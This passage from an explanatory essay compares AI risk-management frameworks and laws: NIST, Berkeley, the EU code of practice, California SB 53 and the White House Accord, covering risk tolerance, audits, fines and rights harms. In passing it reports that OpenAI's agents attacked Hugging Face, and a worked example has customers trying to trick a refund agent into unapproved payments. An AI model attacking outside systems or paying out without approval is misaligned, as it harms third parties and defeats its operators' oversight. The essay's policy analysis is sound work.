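NIST wrote the Generative AI Profile in 2024. It lists twelve risks, including help with biological weapons, invented facts, biased output and breaches of privacy, and suggests more than 200 actions for organisations to choose from as suits them. NIST's framework deliberately doesn't prescribe a risk tolerance, so each organisation sets its own, in words or numbers. The framework says that development and deployment should stop safely when the risk is unacceptable, for example when severe harm is already happening or a catastrophic risk is present. NIST doesn't check whether anyone follows this advice.

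Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published the other profile in 2023 and have since updated it. It is for developers of general-purpose models and is more specific about catastrophic risks. Developers who follow it set thresholds for unacceptable risk, estimate the likelihood and size of possible harms, use outside testers, and decide explicitly whether to go ahead. They still choose the thresholds themselves, and their estimates can be qualitative. Campos and colleagues mention the profile as earlier work in the same direction. Their main addition is to connect a risk tolerance to a test score, and that score to a required level of protection.

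### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Act only briefly covers how to fulfil these duties, so a code of practice, finished in July 2025, provides the detail. Its safety and security chapter is probably the most complete combination of enterprise risk management and AI safety in official use.

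A developer that signs the code must write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Before releasing a model, the developer must identify the model's systemic risks, estimate their probability and severity, decide whether they are acceptable, and report its reasoning to the AI Office. It must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It must also look for others, which none of the twelve companies' frameworks did properly when SaferAI scored them.

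The developer sets the limits itself, as tiers of risk defined mainly by what the model can do. The estimates may be qualitative, such as "moderate." METR (2025) wrote a sample framework for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on this chapter. In it, the developer adds a safety margin that depends on how uncertain it is, and goes ahead only if it considers the risk acceptable. Outside assessments "may inform" that decision.

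The code is stronger on governance. It asks developers to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, advising on it and providing assurance, which comes close to the three lines model. It also generally requires developers to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator.

### How the frameworks compare

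Ziosi and colleagues warn that so many separate efforts could duplicate work and confuse companies about which document applies where. The table compares the five on the most important points.

| Framework | Who sets the tolerance | Must anyone quantify the risk? | Who checks | If a model exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campos | A regulator, ideally; the developer for now | Yes, at least the probability | Internal and outside auditors | Development stops |
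| Shanghai and Concordia | The framework proposes red lines; the developer applies them | No | Mainly the developer, with outside audits for the riskiest open models | The developer suspends release, and possibly development |
| Berkeley profile | The developer | No, but it encourages estimates | The developer and outside testers | The developer doesn't go ahead |
| NIST's Generative AI Profile | The organisation using it | No | Whoever the organisation chooses | Work stops until the risk is manageable |
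| EU code | The developer, under the AI Office's supervision | No | Outside evaluators and the AI Office | The developer delays, restricts or withdraws the model |

Every document in the table says that a developer should not simply go ahead with a model that exceeds the limit. Only the EU code is backed by a public authority that can act against a developer who does.

### Which ones a deployer could use

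An organisation that only deploys AI should start with NIST's profile. It covers ordinary problems such as wrong answers, privacy and faults in a supplier's model, and the organisation can ignore the actions meant for developers. If the organisation wants a certificate, the ISO standards for AI can add structure.

The Campos framework mostly covers training and guarding a model, but its calculation also works well for a deployer. Suppose customers try 400 times a year to get the washing-machine firm's agent to pay £400 without approval. The firm would lose £160,000 a year if every attempt succeeded. If its directors accept a yearly loss of £4,000, its controls have to stop 97.5% of these payments. The firm can send test requests to its own agent, count the wrong payments, and compare the result with its accounts at the end of the year. The method is therefore easiest to use on small, frequent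 losses, although these are the losses for which the public needs it least.

The Berkeley profile has some good questions for a deployer to ask a supplier. The companion by Tse and colleagues is useful to a firm that runs a downloaded model itself, because the model comes without the developer's filters and monitoring and the firm has to provide its own.

The EU code isn't meant for deployers. But Tse and colleagues note that a company can become a model's provider under EU rules if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Training a refund agent on old complaints is very unlikely to change the model that much.

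### What the law requires in December 2026

None of these frameworks is compulsory in itself, not even the EU code, which Meta declined to sign in 2025. But the duties in the AI Act are binding. Stelling and colleagues describe the code as a way for a developer to show that it complies with the Act, and a developer that doesn't sign has to show this some other way.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

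California's SB 53 came into force in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They have to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state, but the law doesn't require an outside audit. It covers risks from models that a company uses only internally, which matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before the research model among them had any customers.

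New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles California's law but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates a state office to oversee developers. Illinois' SB 315 will add annual independent audits from 2028.

| Law | Position in December 2026 | Time allowed for reporting a serious incident | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the code | Enforceable since August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
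| California, SB 53 | In force | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California's maximum fine is much smaller than Europe's. For a developer with revenue of $50 billion a year, the European maximum of 3% of turnover is $1.5 billion. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which the developer takes in about every ten minutes, so it would take 1,500 violations to match the European maximum.

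The deadlines in these laws would not fully have prevented OpenAI's late notice to Services Australia. The laws require a developer to tell a regulator, so the server's owner may still have to wait to find out. Each law also defines an incident differently, so a break-in that exposes no patient records might not count under all of them.

### Enforcing a promise the company wrote

California's law has a more basic weakness because it punishes developers for breaking frameworks they write themselves. Stelling and colleagues add that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation.

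Suppose one developer promises that its filters will stop 99% of dangerous biology requests, and another promises "appropriate safeguards". If both developers' filters stop 96%, the first has broken its promise and could pay $1 million, while the second could probably argue that 96% was appropriate. A lawyer at either company would therefore advise vaguer wording next time. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the present frameworks help a company improve internally more than they help others hold it to account, and a law that relies on them has the same limitation.

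Lawmakers can reduce this incentive by specifying what a framework must contain, as the EU code does in some detail, or by having someone check whether a vague promise commits the developer to anything. Illinois' audits may provide that check, but this depends largely on whether the auditors question a company's decisions or only check its records, as the railway auditors did before the Ladbroke Grove crash. A yearly audit will also often cover models that the developer has already replaced.

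### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it.

These are sensible measures from ordinary corporate risk management, and most of the frameworks SaferAI scored contained little or nothing on internal audit or a board risk committee. On paper, the Accord provides for more independent checking inside American companies than California's law does.

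It differs in that nobody can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding", but it contains no fine and gives nobody the power to stop a release. A company that hires an auditor can choose a lenient one, limit the questions, or ignore the answers. The promises made at the 2024 Seoul summit are roughly comparable because they were also voluntary and public. Twelve companies had published a safety framework by the time SaferAI scored them, but several others that had made the promise had not, and publishing a document is easier than giving an auditor real independence.

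The Accord could still matter if lawmakers make it compulsory, or if investors and insurers start asking for the auditor's report. For now, an American developer would face embarrassment for ignoring the Accord but could lose access to the European market for ignoring the AI Act.

### Who should set the public's tolerance?

A company that sets its own risk tolerance decides how much danger other people will face, and it earns money by setting that tolerance high. Campos and colleagues agree that this is wrong in principle. They say regulators should set the tolerance through democratically legitimate processes, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for aircraft.

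Companies also can't set an acceptable level of risk well on their own, because the public faces the combined risk from all of them. If five developers each accept a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and the chances are independent, the public faces a 4.9% chance a year (1 − 0.99⁵). A regulator that wanted to keep the total to 1% would have to hold each developer to about 0.2%, and to less if a sixth entered the market.

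Campos and colleagues reply that no regulator has set a risk tolerance for AI, and that developers already accept some level of risk through their choice of safeguards. They argue that until a public limit exists, it is better for developers to write down their own, consult the public, and explain any difference from the limits in other industries.

That is right, but a published number should count as disclosure, not permission. Governments may also be closer to setting a limit than the debate suggests. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. This definition sets a severity but no probability. Britain's Health and Safety Executive set a probability for other hazards. Its *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) treats the risk from a major industrial site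 as intolerable if an accident killing 50 or more people would happen there more often than about once in 5,000 years.

Nobody can currently prove that a frontier model meets a risk limit of one in 5,000 a year. But a developer that estimated its own risk at one in 100 a year would at least know that it was asking the public to accept 50 times the risk allowed for a chemical plant. It is harder to settle which public should choose the limit, because a limit set in California or the EU would apply to models that could harm people in Australia, who had no vote on it.

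### Could rules freeze immature methods?

AI risk management is young, and a law that required today's methods might keep them in use after better ones appeared. Suppose a 2025 law had set a threshold of 60% on a particular hacking test. Once every new model passed 60%, the test would no longer separate the more dangerous models from the rest, but developers would still have to run it. They might also train models to do well or badly on it. The Shanghai and Concordia framework needed a second version within a year, and few legislatures amend a law that quickly.

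The usual solution is to put the duty in the law and the method in a document that is easier to change. The AI Act leaves the details to the code of practice, which calls for state-of-the-art methods rather than a fixed test. In California, developers can improve the methods in their own frameworks without a new law, but they must explain any significant changes.

The drawback of flexibility is that it lets a developer choose a convenient method. The objection to fixed rules also applies much more strongly to tests and probability estimates, which may be out of date in a year, than to duties such as setting a deadline for telling victims, having an auditor report to the board, and naming a person who can stop a test. Those duties have changed little in other industries for decades, and several of the failures of 2026 happened because they were missing. Lawmakers could safely write them into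 law now and leave the measurements to a code.

### Harms to people's rights

The legal scholar Karen Yeung questions whether companies can manage risks to fundamental rights the way they manage risks to health and safety. The Campos calculation shows why her objection is serious.

Suppose the washing-machine firm's agent refuses valid refunds more often when customers' names suggest that they are immigrants. Each year it wrongly refuses 200 of these customers a £50 refund, a total of £10,000. Correcting the fault would cost £20,000, and the directors had accepted losses of up to £15,000. By that calculation, the firm should leave the agent alone. But the customers have a right not to face discrimination, and neither a small average loss nor faster service for other customers justifies violating it.

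A higher price on discrimination would change the answer in this case without solving the problem, because the firm would still be treating the right as something it could pay to violate. Rights violations can also be hard to count, because a customer who receives a polite refusal may never find out that someone with a different name got the money.

One reply is that risk management can find such harms without deciding how many are acceptable. The firm could compare refusals across customer groups every month, treat any unexplained difference as a fault, and keep it out of the budget. The AI Act similarly bans certain uses, such as some forms of social scoring, whatever their benefits.

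That works when a rule is clear, but rights can conflict with safety and with each other. A developer that reads users' conversations to catch someone planning an attack intrudes on everyone else's privacy. Courts handle such conflicts by asking whether the intrusion is necessary and proportionate, not by multiplying probability by severity. Yeung's objection is therefore a good reason to keep rights out of the tolerance calculation. It is a weaker reason to avoid that calculation for a pandemic or an attack on a power grid, where the harm is mainly death, injury and damage, and the main difficulty is estimating the numbers.
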